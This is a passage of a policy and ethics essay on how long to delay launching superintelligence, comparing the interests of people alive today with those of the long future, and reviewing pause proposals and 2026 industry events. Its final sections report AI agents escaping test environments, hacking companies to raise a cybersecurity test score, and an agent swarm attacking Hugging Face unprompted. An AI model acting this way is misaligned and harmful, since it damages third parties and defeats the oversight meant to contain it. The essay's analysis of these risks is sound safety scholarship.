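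If the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than the rest, this reply becomes stronger, because a civilisation that doesn't aim at them achieves almost nothing. But most human civilisations might not aim at them either, and the choice of launch date depends on how the two compare.

Barnett recommends suspending judgement while there is so little evidence, but uncertainty can itself be a reason to wait. Suppose an AI civilisation is equally likely to be worth nothing or twice as much as a human one. On average it is worth the same as a human one, so a takeover seems to lose nothing. But if people first found out which was true, they could keep control in the first case and hand it over in the second, raising the average to one and a half times the value of a human future. Waiting helps in this way only if research can answer the question and people would be willing to hand over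 control.

Other critics accept the preference for humanity. A couple may want a baby rather than a robot, and having the baby doesn't wrong any robot. In the same way, people alive today may want human beings to continue, and this wrongs nobody who doesn't yet exist. Barnett replies that people don't seem to want this much, since they spend most of their income on themselves and their families and little on distant generations. That is weak evidence, because one household's savings could never have changed humanity's chance of survival. A vote on whether to accept a much greater risk of extinction in exchange for a few extra years of life would be better evidence.

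He offers a thought experiment instead. In one scenario, everyone enjoys a hundred years of utopia, dies painlessly, and leaves the world to conscious aliens. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, after which a new population of humans takes over. He expects most people to choose the first. They probably would, but this shows only that their preference for humanity has limits, because a century of utopia is so much better than two years of misery that even people with a strong preference for humanity could choose it.

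Barnett is right that the total view doesn't by itself make every AI takeover a catastrophe. But the case for a long delay still holds unless a misaligned civilisation would be nearly as good as a human one, and he hasn't shown that it would be.

### The worked example with a partial loss

If a failed launch keeps a share *k* of the value of a successful one, the launch threshold for the long future becomes

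Since *p** = *h*/((*h* + *r*)(1 − *k*)), raising *k* from 0 to ½ doubles *p** from 1.9% to 3.8% and shortens the best wait from 64 years to 50.

If a failed launch loses only part of the future's value, the best launch date moves earlier, but not by much. Each halving of the loss shortens the wait by 13 or 14 years, because launch risk takes that long to halve. If a failure kept 90% of the value, waiting 19 years would still be justified. Launching immediately is best for the long future only if a failure keeps more than about 96% of that value.

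The share *k* is the value of a failed launch divided by the value of a realistic success, not by that of the best possible future. If a civilisation under human control would reach a tenth of its potential on average and one under misaligned AI would reach a twentieth, *k* is one half. People who expect humans to use the future badly should therefore be less afraid of losing control of it, at least on the total view.

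The best wait for people alive today is still nine years, because a launch that kills them is no better for them if the machines flourish afterwards. If a failure preserves more than about 94% of the long future's value, the total view, which usually favours the later launch, favours the earlier one. Someone who agreed with Barnett that AI successors would be as valuable as humans could then argue for delay only from the interests of people alive today.

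### Futures worse than extinction

The share *k* can also be negative, because some futures would be worse than extinction. Forethought describes one, an "infernotopia", in which the resources of the solar system support huge numbers of beings who live very long lives in excruciating pain.

Even a small chance of such a future can lengthen the best wait. Suppose that one failed launch in a hundred leads to a future a hundred times as bad as a successful one is good, and that the other ninety-nine leave nothing of value. The average failure is then as bad as a success is good. In the worked example, the launch threshold falls to just under 1% and the best wait grows from 64 years to 77. If the bad future were a thousand times as bad, the wait would be 110 years.

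These futures could come about even without a misaligned AI, because someone in firm control of a superintelligence could use it to torture enemies, or could build minds to do unpleasant work and ignore those minds' suffering. If the chance of that is the same whenever the launch happens, it is a reason against launching at all rather than a reason to wait. Anyone who thinks a hellish future is a hundred times as bad as a flourishing one is good should want a launch only if the hellish future is less than a hundredth as likely as the flourishing one.

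Some people think there is a limit to how good the future can be but not to how bad it can be. Making a wonderful society ten times larger doesn't seem to make it ten times better, but ten times as many victims does seem about ten times as bad. If both beliefs are right, the worst possible future could be enormously worse than the best one is good. About 10²² star systems are within reach. If one pleasant solar system is already near the limit of goodness, a chance of about one in 10²² that somebody fills all the reachable systems with suffering would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Forethought treats this as a problem for the idea that goodness has a limit. It is also a reason for caution about maxipok, because anyone who held both beliefs would want to prevent humanity's survival rather than secure it.

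One reason to doubt that the future will contain vast suffering is that beings who can end their lives would do so if those lives were unbearable. The main exception would be suffering that someone inflicts on purpose, for instance to threaten people who care about the victims. But farm animals can't end their lives, and designers might build digital workers without that ability.

Ordinary safety research may not reduce this danger either. An AI that is indifferent to people might kill them all, while one that has partly learned to value them might keep them alive in conditions they would hate. Research that replaced the first kind of failure with the second would lower the risk of extinction but could make failures worse. Someone mainly worried about suffering should therefore ask what kind of safety work would be done during a delay, and whether cruel or reckless people would be more likely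 to hold power by the end of it.

### Giving up superintelligence for good

A permanent ban on superintelligence would itself be an existential catastrophe if it prevented humanity from achieving most of its potential, even though it might look like the safest policy. Bostrom worries that a pause could become a "de facto permaban", so that humanity never gets the benefits superintelligence could bring.

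Few people openly want that result. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, but according to Bostrom they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after genetically engineered geniuses have worked out how to do it safely.

How much a permanent ban would lose depends on what humanity could achieve without superintelligence. Supporting a hundred billion happy people on and around Earth might not require it. If value has a ceiling near that level, a ban would lose little, but if value keeps rising with the number of good lives, staying in one solar system out of 10²² would lose almost all of it. People could also eventually settle other stars with ordinary technology, in which case a ban would slow the expansion without preventing it.

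On the impersonal view, a very long delay and a permanent ban can differ greatly in value. Suppose, as before, that the background hazard starts at 0.1% a year and falls by a tenth each year, so that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving without superintelligence. Suppose also that a future without it is worth half as much as a future with it. Never launching secures about half of the possible value, which is no better than launching today at a 50% risk. Launching after a hundred years, with research cutting that risk by 5% a year, secures almost 99%. For people alive today the two policies are nearly the same, because almost all of them would die either way.

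A delay should therefore be shorter if it might become permanent. If a future without superintelligence is worth very little, a 1% yearly chance that the pause becomes permanent affects the best launch date in the same way as an extra 1% of yearly background existential risk. In the worked example, it cuts the wait that is best for the long future from 64 years to about 20.

However, a permanent ban would have to outlast every later change of mind. No law or taboo against a technology has ever had to survive for a million years, and each new generation could look at the evidence again. Forethought's account of lock-in suggests that advanced AI is what would make a decision last that long, so a civilisation that gave up such AI would lack the best means of making its choice permanent. The danger of a permanent ban is greater if governments enforce it with AI that is too weak to count as superintelligence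 but good enough to watch everyone indefinitely.

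## Combining the two viewpoints

Most people care about both people alive today and future people, so neither the 9-year wait nor the 64-year wait in the worked example is likely to satisfy them. They could add together the value for each group, weight each moral view by how likely it is to be right, or imagine delegates for each view bargaining over when to build superintelligence.

### Adding the two values

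Adding them requires a common unit. Let *W* be the value of securing humanity's long future, measured in life-years per living person. If *W* is 1,400, securing the future is worth as much as giving everyone alive another 1,400 years. The value of launching after *t* years is then

*V*(*t*) = *E*(*t*) + *W*e^(−*ht*)(1 − *p*(*t*)).

*E*(*t*) is the number of years people alive today can expect, and the rest is *W* multiplied by humanity's chance of keeping its long future. The table uses the worked example, with a launch risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year and a background existential hazard of 0.1% a year.

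| Value of the long future (*W*) | Best wait | Launch risk then | Expected years for people alive today | Chance humanity keeps its long future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 years | 32% | 774 | 68% |
| 140 | 10 years | 30% | 773 | 69% |
| 1,400 | 23 years | 15% | 684 | 83% |
| 14,000 | 55 years | 3% | 373 | 92% |
| No limit | 64 years | 1.9% | 309 | 92% |

A *W* of 1,400 adds 14 years to the wait, even though it is tiny by the standards of the total view. If humanity kept its present population for a billion years, a total utilitarian would set *W* at a billion. Lowering it to 1,400 would mean giving a future year of life about 1/700,000 of the weight of a present one.

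It has such a large effect because people alive today lose very little by waiting slightly longer than is best for them. If the launch comes after ten years instead of nine, they lose about one expected year each. The same delay raises humanity's chance of a long future by 1.5 percentage points, which is worth 21 years per person if *W* is 1,400. With each extra year of waiting, the living lose more and the launch becomes safer by less, until the loss and the gain balance after about 23 years.

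Concern for future people has less effect on the best wait if the world is more dangerous or the launch would be safer today. With a background hazard of 1% a year, a *W* of 1,400 lengthens the wait only from 9 years to 14. If the launch risk is 10% today, an immediate launch remains best until *W* reaches about 5,500, because people alive today have so much to lose by waiting. At a *W* of 14,000, the best wait is 15 years.

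There is something uncomfortable about the longer waits in the table. Under Bostrom's constant death rate, 44% of the people alive today would be dead after 23 years. Further delay then looks cheaper partly because fewer of them are left to be harmed by it. If planners instead count everyone alive when they make the decision, including people born during the wait, the launch threshold becomes

*p** = (*m*₀ + *wh* − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r* + *w*(*h* + *r*)),

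where *w* is *W* divided by 1,400. When *w* is zero, this is the threshold for existing people, and as *w* grows, it approaches the threshold for the long future. In a population of constant size, the best wait is then 18 years instead of 23 for a *W* of 1,400, and 42 years instead of 55 for a *W* of 14,000.

### Weighing the views by their probability

A mixed value function suits someone who is sure that both goods matter. Other people are unsure which moral view is correct. They might be 70% confident that only existing people count and 30% confident in the total view.

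Decision-makers could follow the view they find most likely. In the worked example, they would launch after 9 years if they were 51% confident that only existing people count, and after 64 years if they were 49% confident. The result also depends on how finely we divide the theories. Someone might have 10% confidence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, split equally between ten versions at 9% each. They would then follow egoism, despite being 90% sure that it is wrong.

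In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (2017), the philosophers Greaves and Ord examined an alternative that treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. We multiply each option's value on each theory by the probability that the theory is true, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total. It makes sense to lock a bicycle even if the chance of theft is under 5%, because losing it would be much worse than turning a key. In the same way, a moral theory we think unlikely can decide what we should do if far more is at stake on that theory than on its rivals.

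To combine the two viewpoints, we need to compare amounts of value across theories. Suppose one population has an average wellbeing of 50 and a total of 200, while another has an average of 25 and a total of 400. We cannot say whether a loss of 25 on the average view outweighs a gain of 200 on the total view, since neither view includes a way to convert between their units. The comparison is easier for the two views on timing because they agree on how good an extra year is for someone alive now, and disagree only about whether future people count as well.

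In an example using this shared unit, Greaves and Ord suppose that humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people in each century. They also suppose that the present generation can lower the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000 if everyone gives up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing. The sacrifice is equivalent to seven million lives, and it saves 700 million future lives in expectation. The net gain on the total view is 99 times the loss on the person-affecting view, so the sacrifice is worthwhile for anyone whose confidence in the total view is more than about 1% of their confidence in the person-affecting view.

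For launch dates, this method gives the same formula as the mixed value function. Both views count the living, so *E*(*t*) keeps its full weight. *W* is the value of the future on the total view multiplied by the probability that the total view is right. A million-year future at today's population is worth a million life-years per living person, so someone who is 99% sure that only existing people count should set *W* at 10,000 and wait 51 years.

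The total view dominates in this way because its stakes grow with the number of possible future people, while the stakes for the living stay the same. Greaves and Ord show that the total view also outweighs several other theories of population ethics, however unlikely we think it is, as long as the possible population is large enough.

Greaves and Ord qualify this conclusion because of critical-level views, on which creating a person makes the world better only if that person's wellbeing exceeds some level above zero. The stakes on these views grow with population as fast as they do on the total view, so in large populations the views combine into a single theory with an averaged critical level. If the wellbeing of future people is likely to fall below that level, the same calculation favours extinction. They think it would be above that level in most plausible futures.

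### Whether the largest numbers should win

Many people find it absurd that a view they think is almost certainly false should settle the matter. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes a donor choosing between a charity that protects children from malaria and one that converts people to a religion that promises to save them from eternal damnation. The donor barely believes in the religion, but if saving a soul is astronomically better than saving a life, even that slight belief could lead the donor to give all the money to the second charity.

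Greaves and Ord accept that some results of this kind count against the method. For example, no one should set fire to cats for fun because of a tiny chance that doing so is wonderful. But they compare the extinction case to insuring a house, which is sensible even if the chance of ever making a claim is well under 1%. They argue that an honest enquirer should give the total view a probability of at least about 1%, because it is a serious theory with many defenders. They still think someone could reasonably reject the whole method because of such results.

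The insurance comparison works for a million-year future and a 1% probability. It is less convincing for the populations in Bostrom's 2003 paper. If the supercluster could hold 10³⁰ human lives over a billion years, giving the total view a probability of one in a trillion would still lead to a wait of 64 years. With populations that large, changing one's mind about ethics hardly affects the date, which is a good reason to distrust the calculation.

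Another option is to rescale the two views so that each has equal influence, for instance by making the difference between the best and worst options the same size on both. In the worked example, with the two views equally likely, this gives a wait of 17 years if the options include every possible launch date and never launching. If they include only launches in the next 64 years, the wait is 20 years. Greaves and Ord mention this dependence on the list of options as a formal problem with rescaling, but here it shifts the date by only three years.

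### A moral parliament

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea that Bostrom suggested in 2006. We imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely we think it is to be true. The delegates negotiate and vote, and we do what they decide. A theory gets no extra delegates if it implies that more is at stake, so the total view cannot dominate the decision just because the future could be enormous.

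In Newberry and Ord's preferred version, the delegates expect a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a large majority then has a reason to make concessions, since a small party might win. To avoid acting on a fringe view by bad luck, Newberry and Ord stipulate that the option with the most votes actually wins, but that the imaginary delegates don't know this.

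Kaczmarek and colleagues prefer a marketplace to a parliament. In their marketplace, each theory controls a share of a person's resources and can trade with the others. A donor torn between two causes splits the money unless both sides prefer another arrangement. For example, a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer would waste their money by funding opposing charities, so they might agree to buy malaria nets instead.

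We cannot split a launch date like a donation, but we can still work out a bargain. Suppose that half the delegates represent existing people and half represent the long future. If they fail to agree, a coin toss decides between launching after 9 years and after 64. On average, the coin toss gives people alive today about 540 more years and humanity an 80% chance of a long future. A standard rule from the mathematician John Nash, which Kaczmarek and colleagues also use, selects the agreement that maximises

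(gain for one side) × (gain for the other),

with both gains measured from what happens without a deal. Multiplying all of one side's numbers by a million makes every product a million times larger, so it doesn't change which agreement is best.

In the worked example, the delegates agree to launch after 27 years. People alive today can then expect about 640 more years of life, and humanity has an 85% chance of a long future. Both sides do better than they would with the coin toss. The next table compares this bargain with the expected-value method, assuming a million-year future.

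| Probability that the long-future view is right | Best wait by expected value | Wait the delegates agree on |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51 years | 10 years |
| 20% | 63 years | 18 years |
| 50% | 63 years | 27 years |
| 80% | 63 years | 39 years |

How confident we are in each view affects the bargained dates but hardly changes the others, so bargaining is the more sensible guide for someone who is seriously torn between the two views.

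The delegates could do even better by negotiating over more than the date. In the worked example, suppose they agree to double the pace of safety progress to 10% a year and launch after 15 years. People alive today can then expect about 880 more years, and humanity has an 88% chance of a long future. Both sides should prefer this to the 27-year compromise. Delegates for the long future could also support research on ageing, to make a long wait easier for people alive today to accept.

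A weakness of the method is that the result depends on what happens if talks fail. If the alternative to an agreement is an immediate launch instead of a coin toss, the evenly split delegates settle on a delay of about 12 years. Delegates for the long future would accept a much shorter delay to avoid a 50% launch risk. It is not obvious why a calculation about what is right should depend on such a threat.

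Newberry and Ord also worry that majority votes can go in circles, with one option beating a second, the second beating a third, and the third beating the first. This is unlikely to happen with launch dates. If each delegate has a favourite date and likes other dates less the further they are from it in either direction, some date can always beat or tie with all the others.

How many decisions the parliament makes at once is more relevant. If it decides only the launch date, the delegates have nothing else to trade. If it also decides on pensions, hospitals and foreign aid, delegates for the long future might give up all their influence over those issues in return for a later launch. Newberry and Ord note that the theoretical problems disappear if the parliament considers every decision together, but nobody could work out what it would decide.

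### What people alive today want for humanity

The interests of future people can also get some weight because people alive today want humanity to continue. Bostrom acknowledges such preferences in a note but does not include them in his models.

He discusses care for relatives and friends, but only among people already alive. He expects concern for the young and concern for the old to roughly cancel out. Giving priority to the worse off could tip the balance slightly towards waiting, because if the old are worse off, their wishes get extra weight, and the people they love are mostly younger.

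Several critics objected to the omission of future generations. Haggstrom says he cares about them. He also thinks most people are far from caring only about their own wellbeing, which is what the models assume, and that superintelligence should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

One reader of the forum version compared the paper's outlook to that of a person who doesn't want to die and is indifferent to killing others. He argued that existing people care about humanity's future, so a calculation that ignores it does not even describe their interests. He was confident that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone lived happily until they died. He also complained that the paper often presents its conclusions without repeating the assumption they depend on.

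Bostrom answered that he had not claimed the person-affecting stance was correct, and would not endorse it all things considered. He thought it might be one part of a more complex view, or a caucus in a moral parliament, and that studying such parts one at a time is useful. He said the wish that the world not end belonged in the analysis of existential risk that he had "lamely" set aside. He added that governments come closer to benefiting their existing citizens than to benefiting all possible future people equally, and that his earlier papers had worked out the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments behave.

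This is a reasonable defence of studying one view in isolation, but it does not fully answer the objection, because existing people can want humanity to continue. If someone's life goes better when what they want comes true, that wish belongs in the person-affecting analysis too. It then adds a *W* to the calculation. The size of *W* depends on how much living people care, not on how many future people there could be, which also means that astronomical numbers of possible people cannot dominate the result.

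### How people judge extinction

How large *W* should be is partly an empirical question. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of Parfit's comparison to members of the public. Almost all participants ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people as the second best, and one that kills everyone as the worst. But only about a quarter thought, as Parfit did, that the difference between the second and third outcomes was greater than the difference between the first and second.

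The wording changed the results greatly. When the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, nearly half thought the last step was the greater one. About three-quarters did when they were told that humanity would otherwise have a very long and much better future. Many people therefore seem to focus on the immediate deaths unless something draws their attention to what extinction would prevent. The sterilisation result also only partly supports the reader's guess about politicians.

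We can get a rough value for *W* from the first version. Suppose everyone has 40 years left to live. Killing 80% of people loses 32 years of life per living person, while killing the remaining 20% loses another 8 years and the future. If people judge by life-years alone, anyone who thinks the first loss is greater must value the future at less than 24 years per living person. With a *W* that small, the best wait stays at about nine years. People who gave Parfit's answer must value the future at more than 24 years, but their answer sets no upper limit, so it could fit almost any wait between 9 and 64 years.

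Later work suggests that the public does not hold a pure person-affecting view either. In the nine experiments of *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus, Mogensen and colleagues found that participants generally thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones. They also called a population good overall only if it had more happy people than unhappy ones. Both results count against treating new lives as neutral, but neither measures how much present life people would give up for future lives.

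To find that out, researchers would have to ask people to trade longer lives against a risk of extinction, and no such experiment seems to have been published. Haggstrom guesses that an average person offered a life of a thousand years in return for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse would reject the idea as crazy. He may be right, but the refusal would be evidence about *W* only if it came from concern for posterity, and people might instead refuse because they don't believe in the thousand years or because they fear for their own lives.

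A better question would leave out the participants' own survival. It could ask how many years of life they would give up to lower by one percentage point the chance that humanity painlessly dies out after they are gone. A *W* of 1,400 implies that everyone should give up 14 years, a third of what an average person has left, and most people would plausibly refuse. If they would give up only one year, *W* is 100 and the best wait in the worked example is about 10 years.

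Researchers would also need to ask how much people value the distant centuries of their own lives. If people discount their own future by 3% a year, as in many of Bostrom's tables, but still care just as much about whether humanity survives, a *W* of 100 justifies waiting about 58 years instead of 10. Discounting reduces their own gain from a successful launch so much that even a modest concern for posterity outweighs their wish to launch early.

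## Applying the answer when nobody controls the date

In the models, one planner chooses the launch date, but several companies in more than one country are working towards superintelligence, and none needs the others' permission. Bostrom warns that the ideal date may be unattainable, or that the only ways of achieving it may risk a much worse one. Governments also shift the date without intending to. Limits on chip exports, taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to lay off workers would all probably slow AI a little, whatever their purpose.

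Someone who has worked out that a nine-year wait is best still has to say who would wait and what everyone else would do in the meantime.

### Three kinds of pause

In the simplest kind of pause, the leading developer delays its launch for as long as its lead lasts. A company three months ahead of its competitors when superintelligence becomes possible could spend those months on extra safety work and still launch first. No government needs new powers for this, and the pause is unlikely to become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up. If the danger is obvious by then, the competitor might agree to stop too.

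The main weakness is that the pause would be short. Bostrom thinks it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is a few months. The leader also has to be willing to give up that lead. Amodei says Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, but it has never had to do so with a superintelligence ready to launch.

A few months could still matter a lot. In Bostrom's main scenario, where safety research speeds up once the system exists, the first 3.6 months of work lower a 50% launch risk by about 15 percentage points. If research lowered the risk by only 5% a year, the same 3.6 months would lower it by 0.8 points.

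A government moratorium could last for years, because no domestic competitor can end it by catching up. Foreign competitors can still overtake the country that imposes it, and an exemption for national security could move the work into the military. Companies might also spend their time on paperwork that doesn't improve safety. Bostrom expects a moratorium to last too long if it comes from a mass movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence. He thinks it is less likely to last too long if officials introduce it for practical reasons. A law that allowed a launch once developers met a safety standard might be better in theory, but legislators would struggle to define the standard precisely enough.

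An international prohibition could last longest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs and ban research leading towards superintelligence. Members would not trust each other, so they would track AI chips and check how owners use them. People could keep using today's safe AI applications.

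If such a treaty covered every new frontier system, it would close the military loophole, but enforcing it is harder. Strict enforcement would leave nowhere for development to continue, so the ban might never end, and the enforcers might become a global tyranny. If enforcement were loose, development would continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries. Bostrom sees more promise in a limited deal. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors confirmed that the biggest data centres were idle.

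### What each failure costs

People with different views about whose interests count can agree that a pause has failed and still disagree about how much was lost. The table uses Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year and a background existential hazard of 0.1%.

| How the pause fails | Loss for people alive today | Loss for humanity's long future |
|---|---|---|
| A year's delay makes nothing safer | About 2.4% of their future life | About 0.1% of its value |
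| A less careful developer launches first | A higher launch risk | The same rise in risk, with far more at stake |
| The military or a small group takes power | Serious if it starts wars or keeps treatments for itself | Possibly almost everything, if its power lasts forever |
| The pause never ends | Almost all of the gain from superintelligence | Anything from a little to nearly everything, depending on what people can achieve without superintelligence |

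A useless delay is therefore mainly a problem for people alive today. A leading developer's pause can waste only a few months of their time, while a moratorium can waste years. A moratorium or treaty that changes who holds power is a greater danger to the long-term future than a useless delay.

The acceptable risk of a prohibition becoming permanent also depends on the viewpoint. In the worked example, launch risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year. Suppose the choice is between launching now and a prohibition that is meant to end on the best date from each viewpoint but might become permanent. People alive today can expect 700 more years of life with a launch now, 774 with a launch after nine years, and 40 with no launch. For them, the prohibition is worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 10%.

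Launching after 64 years has a 92% chance of success, compared with 50% today. For the long future, the prohibition is therefore worthwhile if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 46%, even if a future without superintelligence is worth nothing.

A pause can also come too early. Bostrom worries that people would decide an early pause had been pointless and refuse another when it mattered. In the worked example, pausing for a year now lowers launch risk from 50% to 47.5%, while pausing for 1.3 years once the system is finished would roughly halve whatever risk remained. The early pause would therefore raise the overall risk if it cut the chance of the later one from 100% to below about 94%.

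Even a campaign that never achieves a pause can do harm. Bostrom suggests that it could draw governments' attention to the strategic value of AI and intensify their rivalry, lead some campaigners to violence, or unite AI companies against safety researchers. If no catastrophe follows, people may also stop listening to those who warned of one. But a failed campaign might win more money for safety research, as a more acceptable alternative to stopping. Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes, so although they are a good reason to design a pause carefully, they are only weak evidence that pauses generally do more harm than good.

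### The cases for a halt and for speed

Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a global ban on building superintelligence because they think it would almost certainly kill everybody. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". That is true of each person alive today, but humanity could outlive them.

The argument for a ban doesn't depend on choosing between the interests of people alive today and those of all future people. If launch risk is 99% and falls by 5% a year, the best wait is 22 years for people alive today and 77 years for the long future. People who hold either viewpoint should therefore support a ban now, though they would disagree about when to lift it. The plan to wait for genetically engineered geniuses would take at least twenty years, because the children would have to grow up. At Bostrom's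 death rate, about two in five people alive today would have died by then. A more realistic estimate is a little under one in five.

According to Bostrom, other advocates of a moratorium think even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation would justify stopping indefinitely. This argument depends on whose interests count. If the risk is 10% and falls by 5% a year, launching immediately is best for people alive today, while counting all future people justifies waiting about three decades. Someone who wants a long halt at that level of risk has to count future people or object to imposing the risk for some other reason.

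Barnett argues for speed on two grounds. He objects to the impersonal case for delay because AI successors might live lives as good as ours, and he is concerned for the people who would die while waiting. Both grounds are necessary. If AI successors would have lives of little value, the long future may still justify waiting for decades. Even if he is right about them, people alive today do best to wait nine years in the worked example, so his argument supports an immediate launch only if the risk is already fairly low or is hardly falling.

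Amodei's position changed during 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he described the dangers of misaligned AI, misuse, concentrated power and job losses, but according to Haggstrom he still insisted on pushing ahead with more capable systems. Amodei wrote that people who don't build AI every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often neat theoretical stories turn out to be wrong. He ended with "We have no time to lose". Haggstrom replies that if laboratory experience undermines the argument for doom, Amodei should say which step fails.

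By September, Amodei wanted companies to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. In November he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

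The benefits he stresses are mostly for people alive now. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. But if AI systems short of superintelligence can do that, people alive today lose less by waiting for superintelligence. The authoritarian control he fears matters for both people alive today and future generations, and more for future generations if it would be permanent.

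Amodei also argues that a leading company can move the rest of the industry towards better safety practices. Mowshowitz objects that a company racing to stay in front encourages its competitors to race too, and that a company could set a good example from second place. This objection matters for the first kind of pause, because a developer can use up a lead only if it has one, and trying to gain one may bring the dangerous moment closer.

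### Whether humanity has to agree

A surgeon who is certain an operation would help a patient still needs the patient's permission. Haggstrom makes a similar demand of AI developers in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He accepts that asking for everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. In his 2026 criticism of Bostrom, he says leaving consent out altogether suggests a "shockingly elitist mindset".

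One could reply that most people misunderstand their own interests and would welcome an early launch if they thought it through. Haggstrom calls this paternalism. He objects to imposing a 95% chance that everybody dies in order to offer people very long lives, though he doesn't reject every form of paternalism.

Haggstrom has a harder time explaining why a majority is enough. A patient who votes against surgery has not consented to it, even if most of the hospital ward votes in favour. Likewise, if 60% of the world agreed to a launch, more than three billion people would face the risk without having agreed to it. Haggstrom is asking for something closer to democratic authority, which people accept for taxes and sometimes for wars. That may be the right standard, but it needs a different justification from the one for requiring a patient's consent.

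Waiting also affects people who haven't agreed to it. An 85-year-old may want to take the risk now, but a younger majority could vote for a delay longer than she will live. Haggstrom could answer that a failed launch would kill people, whereas nobody causes deaths from old age. That answer is less convincing if governments use force to stop a launch she wants. A fair vote would therefore have to compare several dates rather than treat waiting as a default that needs no approval.

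If people voted purely in their own interest, they might well settle on a date between the two dates in the worked example. A forty-year-old in a rich country, who is near the median age of the world's adults, should want to wait about 20 years. Younger voters should prefer a later date, and most older voters an earlier one. Requiring a two-thirds majority would delay the launch further, because more young voters would have to agree.

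Nobody can properly inform voters about a risk that some experts put near zero and others at 99%, and children and future people can't vote. But these problems affect every way of deciding, including leaving the decision to a company. Haggstrom's argument is most convincing against a few executives launching on their own judgement, because they have no better claim than anyone else to accept the risk on humanity's behalf.

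### What companies and governments did in 2026

OpenAI revealed in July that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, says in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the attack forced the company to pause its training. He said elsewhere that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

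In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both refuse than if both cooperate. Two companies might both prefer slowing down together to racing each other. But each has reason to race, because racing puts it ahead if the other slows down and keeps it from falling behind if the other races. Amodei's company has said that a pause by one laboratory would merely "change who the front-runner is".

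More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026). By mid-July, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all called for regulation (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In the five weeks before that, the US government had twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models, so governments can already affect release dates.

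OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, after an agent escaped from a training environment. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all leading companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that people's control over the future is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it.

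They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. That commitment is much stronger than the models support for people alive today, because someone who lives for centuries under a benevolent AI may be far better off than someone who dies at eighty. The commitment makes more sense if self-government is a large part of what makes the long future valuable.

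Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen if one didn't. They do suggest a measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before developers train it further on particular tasks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already published the company's scores so that others could compare theirs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures.

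Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with his own company's scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says he is eager to work on shared measures but thinks perplexity has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He objects that perplexity does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, when developers reward it for solving problems, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores lower on Anthropic's measure of general ability, 137 to 149, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

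Companies could also worsen their perplexity scores without making their models weaker. A limit on the first stage would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. He would also track a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

Anthropic is slowing down a little on its own. It will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build the next one, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts the 14 days with the 60 to 90 that Amodei himself recommended. He says the training delay helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

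Congress has not yet limited the pace of development. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, committed OpenAI to supporting mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, and to supporting state laws until Congress passes national rules. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December, each of which would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is longer than the 1.3-year final pause recommended in Bostrom's main scenario.

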